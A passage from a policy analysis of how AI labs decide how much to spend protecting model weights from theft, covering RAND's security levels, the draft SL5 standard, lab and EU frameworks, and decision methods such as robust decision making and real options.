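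AI labs could make the same argument about foreign intelligence services, but it would be weaker. A government that bombed an American reactor would be starting a war, so the armed forces protect the plant partly by deterring the attack. The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent against copying a lab's weights, because the theft may never be discovered. The armed forces also don't defend labs' networks against foreign hackers. Labs can leave defence against states to the government only if the government takes on the job, for example by sharing intelligence, vetting staff or helping to build secure facilities.

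### How RAND built its scale

RAND's security levels apply the same idea to AI, though only as advice. RAND based them on interviews with 32 experts: 14 from AI companies (including eight in security), six from national security agencies, six from the wider security industry, four independent AI specialists, and two insider-threat specialists.

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, ranging from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to secret cases.

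RAND then scored how feasible each vector was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The experts made estimates, commented on provisional scores and debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when attackers of that class had already carried it out.

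RAND used the scores to sort protections into levels. A protection against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for the three weaker classes but more for one or both of the state classes, so a lab needs protection against those eight only if it names a state as its attacker. RAND settled the rest of each benchmark through further rounds of discussion, because some measures, such as having several independent layers of security, aren't specific to one attack.

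The scores assume that an attacker already wants the weights and concern whether it would succeed, so they don't measure how likely it is to try. They do take into account which methods it would choose. RAND asked the experts to consider whether an attacker that needed a method would be willing to use it, given the cost and the risk. A state that could storm a building but wouldn't dare to should therefore get a low score for armed break-ins.

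A lab can't copy the scores into its own table of success probabilities. The scores are for an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they are likely to overstate an attacker's chances against a better-protected lab. An attack also counts as successful if it directly helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The chance of completing the whole theft could be much lower than the score for any one step, or higher if the attacker has many alternative routes.

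The experts' disagreements also affect how much a level is worth to a lab. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. For SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 measures were enough against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. Some experts insisted that a lab must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The most controversial measures at the top two levels were those that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most. A lab that pays for SL4 is therefore paying a high price for measures whose effect on states is disputed.

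An attacker who can't get the weights may instead go after algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND built a matching five-level scale for them in a later report.

### A draft standard for the top level

RAND's benchmark for SL5 summarised security measures, some of which still needed developing. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI labs, data-centre companies and government, has begun turning the benchmark into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of these requirements, came out in March 2026.

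The draft describes its attacker more concretely than RAND's definition does. The lab must be able to face the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They spend years on the operation, have a budget of up to $1 billion, and can use access their state has built up over decades.

To stop such an attacker, the lab would keep its most capable models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only approved and digitally signed code could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief down even if every other defence failed. At one megabit per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about six months. Staff who needed to move more data than the limit allowed would have to carry it on encrypted drives.

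These restrictions would be hard to reconcile with selling a model to millions of customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to get more of a model's value from using it internally than from selling access. The restrictions would still get in the way of research. Labs that train one model across several distant sites might have to stop doing so or find a new method, because the sites would need to exchange far more data than the limit allows.

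The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting chip makers to add security features. It leaves some hard problems open. Nobody can yet reliably detect malicious material that a sophisticated attacker has hidden in training data, and private companies may not be able to vet their employees well enough. The draft sets out five tiers of vetting as the closest a company can get to government security clearances, and suggests that labs may need new legal powers or classified contracts to go further. A lab may therefore be unable to achieve SL5 in full, even if it is willing to pay for it.

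The draft keeps RAND's qualifier "plausibly" in its definition of SL5 and doesn't give the probability that an attack would succeed, so a lab with a 20% ceiling couldn't tell whether a facility built to the standard would stay within that ceiling.

### The attackers that labs name

Labs and regulators now use versions of this rule to decide how well to protect a model. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

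| Document | Attackers it names | What calls for stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For the whole industry, from opportunistic thieves up to top-tier states | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate AI research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those that match RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4 | Reaching a "critical capability level", with SL4 for automating AI research |
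| OpenAI, April 2025 | No single class; it lists types of security control instead | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
| EU code, July 2025 | Outsiders not backed by a state, insiders, and any others the company expects | The model's current and expected capabilities |

All four make protection depend on what the model can do. A lab can't directly measure how much harm a model would do in the wrong hands or how attractive it is to steal, but both increase with capability, so capability is a reasonable stand-in. The lab can also test capability before anyone attacks. By the same logic, the EU code lets a company skip the security measures for any model less capable than one the public can already download.

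Under each of these documents, the company has a large say in which attackers it defends against, so none of them works quite like a design basis threat. The EU code requires each company to specify the attackers its defences are meant to stop and sets a minimum, but that minimum doesn't include state attackers. An earlier draft of the code referred to RAND's SL3 as the goal.

Anthropic's policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for every leading developer if models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following its recommendations unilaterally. It plans to maintain or improve its current protections and to fund ambitious research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers.

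The recommendation for automated AI research is meant to stop theft by groups backed by top-tier states, but RAND designed SL4 to stop those states' standard operations and reserved SL5 for their top priorities. A model that could automate AI research seems likely to be one of those priorities. The policy partly allows for this with a request that developers prepare for the strongest plausible attacker not restrained by a credible safety regime.

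Anthropic committed in earlier versions of its policy to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It weakened this commitment in February 2026, arguing that a developer that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful ones. Under the July version, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if the company has a clear lead and lacks a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Google DeepMind also addresses its recommended security levels to the whole field, arguing that one company's security achieves much less if others don't match it.

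AI labs that choose which attackers to defend against have a commercial reason to choose weaker ones. Nuclear plants have less of this problem. One regulator decides which attacker every American plant must be able to stop, so an owner who pays for more guards doesn't lose business to an American competitor who has hired fewer.

### The dispute over insiders

Small changes in how a policy describes an attacker can greatly reduce what a lab has to build. Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). An earlier version of its policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people that ASL-3 security had to stop. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and called this a minor revision.

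Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly lowered the requirement just before the announcement.

Whether the revision was minor depends on what "sophisticated" means. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition is based on access rather than skill, so it includes ordinary engineers with the right permissions, and it covers the insiders best placed to steal the weights. RAND's third attacker class, by contrast, includes disgruntled employees, and reducing insider risk is a main purpose of SL3.

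Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights, lets only approved devices connect to the systems that hold them, and limits outgoing data so that a large transfer takes longer and is easier to detect. These controls would hinder many insiders, but the exclusion means Anthropic doesn't claim they are enough.

In the worked example, a similar exclusion could change the budget. Suppose a criminal group bribes an employee in a quarter of its attempts, and that this raises its chance of success against Hardened from 10% to 60%. Its average chance is then 22.5%, above the 20% ceiling. A lab that counts bribed employees therefore needs a stronger option than Hardened, while a lab that excludes them can set its budget at 100.

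### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels (ProtoThema, *No one is safe*, 2026). Companies at that level should withstand conventional cyberattacks but remain vulnerable to spying by technically advanced states. The newspaper gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

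Reuters could not confirm the account, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3 and that SL3 was well below what was needed against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs could do much more and should be required to, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

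Anthropic replied that protecting the most powerful models from states was a national security matter that required companies and governments to work together, and that it needed to invest more. It pointed to steps it had already taken, including delaying training and moving staff. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

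Anthropic's reported rating agrees with what the company has published. Its August 2026 risk report limited ASL-3 to stopping criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That covers most of the outsiders in RAND's third class but leaves out many of the insiders, which is roughly what "slightly below level three" would mean. Anthropic also wrote that no leading developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI's rating is harder to check from published material because the company's 2025 framework doesn't name the attackers it has to stop.

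The August report also gives reasons to expect the gap to grow. Labs are adding computing capacity from many providers, some with weaker security than others. They are also making it harder to misuse models without stealing the weights, for instance by checking customers' identities more strictly. These measures make theft relatively more attractive to someone who wants an unrestricted model.

### The judgement behind the choice of attacker

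A lab that leaves the probability of an attempted attack out of its calculation still has to judge that probability when it chooses which attackers to stop. RAND's list of attack vectors includes a military takeover, but no lab plans to defeat an army on its own. The obvious reasons are that such an attack seems very unlikely and that defending against it would cost far too much. A lab makes the same two judgements, less obviously, when it decides whether to build defences against a criminal group or a state intelligence service.

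The documents show both judgements. Anthropic's recommendations refer to the strongest "plausible" attackers, and plausibility is a loose kind of probability. In its February risk report, Anthropic explained that states and sophisticated insiders were out of scope because stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made. That reason is about cost and progress, and it would hold even if a state were certain to attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also considered cost when it asked what private guards could reasonably be expected to do.

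The lab can work backwards from its choice to find the hidden judgement. Suppose it adopts a 10% ceiling for the state service and spends the extra 3,600 on Isolated instead of stopping at Restricted. If external harm is included and the service is the only attacker, that step breaks even at a 24% chance of an attempt.

Isolated also helps against the other two attackers, so a fuller calculation includes them. On the higher set of guesses used earlier (15% for criminals, 10% for a state service and 5% for a top-priority operation), the extra spending is worthwhile if a theft would do at least about $84 billion of harm. On the lower set (7%, 2% and 1%), the figure is about $383 billion. A board can defend the 10% ceiling if it finds losses that large believable. Otherwise, either it has set the ceiling too low or it has some other reason for it, such as a duty to keep the model from a state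 whatever the expense.

A supporter of the rule can accept all this and reply that the judgement is at least public and open to checking. Outsiders can't do much with a lab's private estimate that a state has a 2% chance of attacking. If the lab announces that its defences should stop criminal groups but not states, a government can decide whether that is good enough, an auditor can test it, and a rival can be held to the same standard. The argument over Anthropic's insiders was possible only because the company had published whom it meant to stop and how that had changed. Similarly, GAO could criticise the nuclear regulator because it could compare successive drafts of the regulator's description of the attacker.

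Publication doesn't bind anyone, however. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and concludes that the policy depends on trust. Some of the details critics would need are also secret. The August risk report lists ten controls that protect the weights, but Anthropic has redacted the caveats on six of them, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but the redactions also hide them from everyone else. The nuclear regulator handles this by keeping the details secret and inspecting the plants itself. AI labs could similarly give cleared outside auditors the unredacted list.

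Auditors would find it much easier to test a lab's claim to stop criminals than its claim to stop top-priority operations. They can check whether a lab has the measures on RAND's list, and they can hire skilled hackers to imitate a criminal group. Nuclear inspectors can imitate a squad of gunmen fairly well too. But nobody can hire a team with years of preparation, a billion dollars and a stock of software flaws unknown to anyone else. The closest substitute would be a government's offensive hackers, who could attack a lab with its permission and report what they found. Without such a test, a claim to stop top-priority operations would rest mainly on expert opinion, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether stopping them is possible.

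## Testing a budget against many scenarios

A lab that leans towards one package can test it under a great many combinations of assumptions and look for those in which it would regret the purchase. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out this approach, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They call an option robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it isn't the best option in any of them.

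### How robust decision making works

1. Analysts list the options, the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them, usually in the form of a computer model.
2. The computer combines different values of the uncertainties into hundreds, thousands or even millions of futures, and runs every option through them.
3. For each run, it records the option's regret compared with the best option for that future.
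4. The analysts choose an option that usually has low regret, then search for futures in which its regret is high.
5. They work out what those failures have in common, redesign the option and test it again.
6. When they can't improve it further, they calculate how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another option became the better choice.

Testing a budget against many scenarios uses probabilities only at the end, and only for the few futures that could change the decision, whereas expected-loss formulas need them at the start. The method also differs from minimax regret because one terrible future doesn't settle the choice by itself. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

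The 2003 study applied the method to how the world economy could grow for a century without ruining the environment. One early candidate policy stopped pollution per unit of output from rising after 2010. It looked robust until a computer search found a future in which cutting pollution cost poorer countries about ten times as much as it had in the past, and the policy wrecked their economies. Lempert and colleagues then added a safety valve, which relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost went above 1% of output.

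The revised policy was tested against 2,278 futures and had high regret in 51. A different policy would have been the better choice only if policymakers considered each of those 51 futures nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. That margin is narrower than it sounds, because the 51 futures would then have a combined probability of less than 19%, which someone worried about the environment might well believe.

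### A version small enough to do by hand

A lab that faces only one kind of attacker can do much of this without a computer. The attempt probability and the loss affect a package's total cost only through their product, so the lab can work out which package is cheapest for each value of that product. The figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars, as before.

| Cheapest package | Product for a state service | Product for a top-priority operation |
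|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Below 333 | Below 2,000 |
| Hardened | 333 to 750 | Never cheapest alone |
| Restricted | 750 to 24,000 | 2,000 to 7,200 |
| Isolated | Above 24,000 | Above 7,200 |

Against a state service, the Restricted package is the cheapest across a 32-fold range in the product of the chance of an attempt and the resulting loss. Suppose one director expects a 5% chance of an attempt and a loss of 200,000, while another expects a 40% chance and a loss of 10,000. The product is 10,000 for the first director and 4,000 for the second. Both fall within the range, so the directors should vote for the same package even though they disagree about both the chance and the loss.

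The next question is whether the chance of an attempt multiplied by the loss could exceed 24,000. It can't if the lab counts only its private loss of 10,000. With a loss of 100,000, the chance of an attempt would have to exceed the 24% break-even found earlier. With a loss of 1 million ($1 trillion), it would only have to exceed 2.4%. Someone who wants Isolated because of ordinary state operations therefore has to argue that a theft would do enormous harm to the public.

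Restricted is much less robust against a top-priority operation, because it is the cheapest option over only a 3.6-fold range. Experts could easily disagree by more than that about the attempt probability alone.

A small grid shows the remaining steps. Its 20 futures pair each of four probabilities of an attempt by a state service with each of five possible losses. Each cell gives the cheapest package, with Restricted's regret in brackets.

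| Attempt probability | Loss 3,000 | Loss 10,000 | Loss 30,000 | Loss 100,000 | Loss 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Baseline (379) | Baseline (330) | Baseline (190) | Restricted (0) | Restricted (0) |
| 3% | Baseline (337) | Baseline (190) | Restricted (0) | Restricted (0) | Restricted (0) |
| 10% | Baseline (190) | Restricted (0) | Restricted (0) | Restricted (0) | Isolated (900) |
| 30% | Restricted (0) | Restricted (0) | Restricted (0) | Isolated (900) | Isolated (9,900) |

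Suppose the lab counts a package as failing in a future if it costs over 500 more than the best package for that future. Restricted fails in three of the 20 futures, Baseline and Hardened in ten each, and Isolated in 17. Isolated would have lower average regret than Restricted only if the three futures in which Restricted fails were each at least 4.7 times as likely as each of the others, giving the three a combined probability of at least about 45%.

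The lab could also ask its engineers for another package. If they could design one that cost 1,000 and cut the service's chance of success to 10%, it would be the cheapest option for products between 6,000 and 60,000. It would cost at most 1,500 more than the best choice anywhere in the grid, compared with 9,900 for Restricted.

### Scenario discovery

In a grid of 20 futures, it is easy to see that Restricted fails in the bottom right-hand corner. With thousands of futures and a dozen uncertainties, analysts need a computer to find the pattern. Scenario discovery is the search for a few simple conditions that describe the failures, such as an attempt probability above one figure and a loss above another. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied it to water management in California and proposed basing written scenarios on the results.

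PRIM, a widely used algorithm, starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the top or bottom of one variable's range. It picks the cuts that leave the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. Lempert judges the resulting conditions by their density (the share of futures meeting them that end in failure), their coverage (the share of all failures that meet them) and whether people can understand them.

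Increasing density often reduces coverage. In the grid, the conditions "at least 10%" and "at least 100,000" select four futures, including all three failures, so coverage is 100% and density is 75%. Raising the first condition to 30% increases density to 100% but reduces coverage to 67%. A lab that wants a warning should probably use the 10% condition, which includes one false alarm but misses no failures.

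Larger analyses can force a worse compromise. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, EMA Workbench's guide to open-source software for this kind of analysis, works through 882 cases, of which 89 are of interest. PRIM finds a group made up entirely of cases of interest, but the group needs limits on six variables to describe it and contains only about half of the 89. A board would struggle to remember six conditions and would get no warning about the other half.

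Simple upper and lower limits also fit the lab's problem badly, because Restricted fails when attempt probability times loss is above about 27,000, which is the 24,000 crossing point plus an allowance for the 500 margin. The lab can fix this by giving the algorithm the product as an extra variable. This is easier than switching to an algorithm that can draw slanted boundaries, and *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* found that one such algorithm did no better than PRIM or an older decision-tree method.

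### The study of terrorism insurance

Researchers at RAND used robust decision making on a security problem in 2007. According to RAND, insurers quickly withdrew from covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the remaining cover was expensive. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the largest losses. By 2007 Congress had to decide whether to extend the programme, and nobody could say how likely another large attack was.

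*Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared three options for the government's terrorism insurance programme: keeping it, letting it expire, and keeping it while requiring insurers to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It tested each option over a wide range of scenarios. The measures included how many businesses had cover, how much loss went uncompensated and what taxpayers paid.

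For conventional attacks, keeping the programme did better than letting it expire. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that it also typically saved taxpayers money if an attack caused less than $40 billion in property and workers' compensation losses. The government saved more on aid for uninsured victims than it paid out under the programme. Members of Congress could accept this result without agreeing on how likely an attack was.

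The researchers also concluded that the programme lowered the average yearly cost to taxpayers, but only by assuming that attacks above $40 billion were far less likely than smaller ones. This is a much weaker claim than a numerical forecast, and a lab could similarly assume that top-priority operations are far less likely than standard ones.

The third option, requiring insurers to cover unconventional attacks with no other change, did badly. Dixon and colleagues found that it had little benefit for those attacks and could have significant unintended effects on cover for conventional ones. The final study therefore looked at changing the terms as well. The law capped insured losses at $100 billion, but insurers weren't sure the cap would hold. The option did better when combined with firmer assurances about the cap and a smaller share for insurers to pay before government support began.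 Lempert called the combination "a robust strategy" because it dealt with insurers' doubt about the cap. RAND's *The Federal Role in Terrorism Insurance* therefore recommends specific reforms for unconventional attacks. The researchers improved the option by finding out why it failed, without learning anything new about terrorists' plans.

### Written scenarios and tabletop exercises

Many organisations prepare for the future with a few written scenarios. Others hold tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through what they would do at each stage of an invented incident. Both are cheap and can prepare people to act. Lempert and colleagues give the example of Shell, which responded more nimbly to the collapse of oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already thought through a similar scenario.

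An exercise can also turn up facts that the lab's table should include but doesn't. An engineer might mention that a contractor still holds an old set of access keys, an attack route the security team had overlooked. The exercise might also reveal slow response times, such as nobody with authority to cut the connection being reachable within six hours on a Sunday. In that time, a thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could finish copying two terabytes of weights, which would take about four and a half hours.

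The lab can then correct its estimates. Suppose the slow response gives a state service a 30% chance of success against Restricted instead of 20%. The range over which Restricted is cheapest then shrinks from 750–24,000 to 1,000–14,400. The lab might fix the slow response with a new on-call rota, which costs far less than a new package.

Stories are a poor guide to probability, however. A detailed account of a spy who befriends an engineer, learns about an office move and walks out with a drive is more gripping than "an insider steals the weights", but it must be less likely, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen. If a story has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 3% chance. Lempert and colleagues also cite research showing that people are drawn to plots about a single dramatic event and tend to neglect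 slow change. A lab's staff may therefore prepare for a raid on the data centre and overlook the gradual spread of access permissions.

The choice of scenarios also reflects the people who write them. Specialists in network security will probably write about network intrusions, and an executive may leave out a scenario in which the company's own deadline causes the breach. Lempert and colleagues call any small selection of scenarios "ultimately arbitrary". They add that people working through a scenario in their heads usually consider no more than three key variables, whereas the lab's full example has three attempt probabilities, a loss and 12 success probabilities.

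*Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems confronting change* (2025) likewise warns that a few scenarios chosen in advance can miss extremes and important dynamics. It also criticises the usual practice of summarising a large set with an overall robustness score, because the score omits much of what happened in each simulation. A lab can use each method to correct the other by taking attack routes and response times for the model from exercises, and basing the next exercise on futures in which the favoured package fails.

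### How the choice of scenarios affects the answer

A large set of scenarios contains hidden guesses about probability, as do the ranges that FAIR analysts enter. Suppose a computer draws thousands of futures from the same ranges as the grid, 1% to 30% for the chance that a state service makes an attempt and 3,000 to 300,000 for the loss. If it treats all values in each range as equally likely, Isolated does better than Restricted in about 40% of the futures. If it treats each doubling as equally likely, so that 1% to 2% comes up as often as 10% to 20%, Isolated does better in only about 6%. Either figure would be misleading as Restricted's failure rate, because it depends on how the analyst chose to sample the ranges.

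The limits of the ranges matter just as much. If the lab had left the 300,000 column out of its grid, Restricted would fail in one future instead of three. That future would have to be about 55 times as likely as each of the others, instead of 4.7 times, for Isolated to have the lower average regret. The crossing point of 24,000 does not depend on which scenarios the lab chooses, so it is safer to show a board.

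Lempert and colleagues think the main danger is a set of futures that isn't diverse enough, so they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. This is good advice for finding failures, since analysts can examine a strange future and discard it. It is riskier when analysts count failures or calculate average regret, because every implausible future they keep affects the result.

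Running more simulations can't reveal a mistake that all of them share. When Zhang and Malacaria tested their chosen security controls on new scenarios, they used the same maps of possible attacks. The test could therefore show how well their choices held up if a control's strength had been misestimated, but not what would happen if an attacker used a route missing from the maps.

The lab's grid has the same weakness. It assumes that a state service has a 5% chance of success against Isolated. Suppose the service could recruit an engineer who works inside the isolated facility, and this raised its chance to 20%. Isolated would be no better than Restricted against the service and would cost 3,600 more, however high the attempt probability or the loss. Running more futures would not reveal this, because none of them includes such a recruit.

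To deal with this problem, Lempert and colleagues asked a group of experts to invent surprises that might defeat their favoured policy. They changed the model to include three: a leap in technology, a global epidemic and a future generation that cares nothing for today's values. None of them defeated the policy, but the leap in technology weakened the case for it. A different choice was now justified if futures in which the policy failed were about five times as likely as other futures, rather than nearly ten times. A lab could likewise ask its red team, and outsiders who had no part in building its model, to suggest attackers that the model leaves out.

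## Spending in stages and revising the budget

A lab can spend part of its budget on protection now and decide on the rest when it knows more. Waiting works best when a defender can add protection quickly and survive the losses in the meantime. Labs guarding model weights often can't do either, because the strongest defences take years to build and the first theft may do most of the damage.

### The value of waiting

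A real option is the opportunity, without the obligation, to make, postpone or abandon an investment. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied the idea to security in 2003, using the example of an invented company. The company can hire a security consultancy for the year for a nonrefundable $1 million. The consultants would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability. After one month, the company will know which.

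If the company hires the consultants immediately, it expects to prevent $1.44 million in losses, for a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, it can hire them only if the monthly figure turns out to be $200,000. This gives it a 50% chance of gaining 11 × $200,000 − $1 million = $1.2 million, for an expected gain of $600,000. Being able to wait is therefore worth $160,000.

Gordon and colleagues use this to explain why companies often invest only after a breach. After its 2013 breach, for example, the retailer Target brought forward a planned investment of about $100 million in chip cards. But the invented company benefits from waiting because a month without the consultants costs it at most $200,000. *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2018) points out that the strategy relies on learning from a "non-catastrophic incident".

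A lab can still benefit from waiting if it expects to learn something without suffering a theft. Suppose the lab in the worked example is equally confident in its two advisers, and a government briefing in three months will show which of them is right. Buying Restricted for the whole year has an expected total cost of $782 million (amounts are again illustrative). If the lab can pay for packages by the month, it could start with Hardened and move up to Restricted only if the more worried adviser is right. That lowers the expected total cost to $744 million.

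If the briefing is more than about six months away, the extra risk under Hardened outweighs the saving. Waiting for the briefing is also useful only if it could change the decision. If the lab sets the loss at 100,000 to include harm to everyone else, Restricted is better under both advisers' guesses, so the lab has no reason to start with Hardened.

Companies can learn about their likely losses sooner by sharing information. Gordon and colleagues extend their example by letting the company join a group whose members report their breaches to one another. The reports predict the consultants' value with 85% accuracy. The company now hires the consultants immediately if the reports point to high losses and otherwise waits, which raises its expected gain from $600,000 to $646,000. Gordon and colleagues assume that membership is free and that every member reports honestly, but competing AI labs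 might not be honest about their breaches.

### Pausing instead of stopping

Chronopoulos and colleagues study a firm whose attack costs rise and fall unpredictably. The firm can shut down a project for good or, in a second version of the model, suspend it until a better security control becomes available. In their numerical example, a firm using a now-or-never calculation would shut the project down once attack costs reach 27. Their formula raises that threshold to 36 if costs have a yearly volatility of 10%, and to 45 at 20%. A firm that closes a project permanently can't benefit if costs fall again, so it should wait for stronger evidence before closing.

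The firm in this study should stop sooner if it can restart with better defences. Similarly, a lab needs less evidence to postpone training a model than to abandon it. However, the firm can watch its attack costs grow, whereas a lab may get no warning before its weights are stolen.

*Investments in Information Security* (Herath and Herath, 2008) combines real options with a Bayesian review of each investment after the firm has made it. According to Chronopoulos and colleagues, Herath and Herath recommend investing in stages, so that a firm can see how an intrusion detection system performs before paying to improve it, and tested the approach on real email and spam data. A firm receives so much spam that it soon learns how well its filter works. A lab can learn as quickly about its defences against common attacks, but not about those against a rare state operation.

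### Repairing weaknesses after an attack

Böhme and Moore's iterated weakest link model describes a defender who doesn't know which weakness attackers will use next. In each round, the defender chooses which weaknesses to fix, and the attacker, who knows what every attack would cost, uses the cheapest one left. If the defender is unsure about those costs, it may do best to leave some weaknesses open and fix each one only after attackers use it.

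Suppose a system has ten weaknesses that each cost 10 to fix, but attackers would exploit only three of them, and each attack would cost the defender 15. Fixing all ten in advance costs 100. Waiting for the three attacks and then fixing those weaknesses costs 45 in losses and 30 in repairs, or 75 in total, so waiting is cheaper. If each attack cost more than about 23, the defender should fix everything first. For a lab that would lose 10,000 from a theft, waiting would cost far more than fixing everything in advance.

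The defender could also pay to find out which weaknesses matter. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds this option to the model by including security work during software development, which reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. In the example, a review that identified the right three weaknesses would let the defender spend only 30, so it would be worth up to 45.

### Learning from attacks without probabilities

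*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proved that a defender who learns from attacks can do nearly as well as one who had the best fixed plan from the start. In its model, the defender divides a fixed budget among the steps an attacker could take through a system, and spending on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker to use.

The defender begins with no knowledge of the system's weaknesses, the attacker's goals or the probability of any attack. After each attack, it moves some of its budget towards the steps the attacker used, favouring those that are cheaper to defend. Barth and colleagues compare the result with the best fixed division of the same budget, chosen by someone who knows the whole system. If every step is equally hard to defend, the attacker's average extra profit per attack is at most

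*B* × [√(ln *E* ÷ 2*T*) + (ln *E* + 1) ÷ *T*]

where *B* is the budget, *E* is the number of steps and *T* is the number of attacks. For a system with 100 steps, the limit falls as follows.

| Number of attacks | Most the attacker can gain per attack, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|
| 1 | 712% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |

The learning defender can do better than a planner who misjudges what the attacker wants. Suppose a system has ten equally exposed targets, but the attacker values only one. A planner who doesn't know which one it is would spread the budget evenly, giving the attacker ten times the return it would get against the best plan. The learning defender finds the valuable target by watching where the attacks go.

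The result depends on the defender seeing the attacks, surviving them and moving its budget freely. Weight theft breaks all three conditions. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed in critical US networks for months or years without detection. A lab may lose most of what it was protecting in the first successful theft, and it can't move money already spent on an isolated building to security staff. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reactive approaches are "ill-suited" to catastrophic attacks because the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned. Their proof also covers only how to divide a budget, not how large it should be.

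But many of the early steps in a theft meet the conditions. Attackers send deceptive emails and try stolen passwords all the time, and a lab can detect many of these attempts and survive most of them. It can reasonably move staff and money towards the methods it sees most. Barth and colleagues advise defenders to consider all past attacks, giving less weight to older ones, instead of overreacting to the latest.

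### Defences that take years to build

How long a lab can safely wait depends on how quickly it could act once it decides to. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders, and says that a lab can introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. If a lab decides too late that it needs SL3, it may be exposed for about a year.

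SL5 takes much longer because its buildings and chips need years of preparation. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so a lab that asks afterwards has to wait for a later chip. IAPS says that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way.

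A lab can still do some of this work in stages. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. But a lab that waited for proof of a top-priority operation before starting an isolated facility would get the facility years too late.

### Buying the ability to act quickly

In an essay for IFP, Sella Nevo proposes dealing with these delays by developing the tools and facilities for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them. Nevo writes that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. The SL5 Task Force similarly wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of choosing to.

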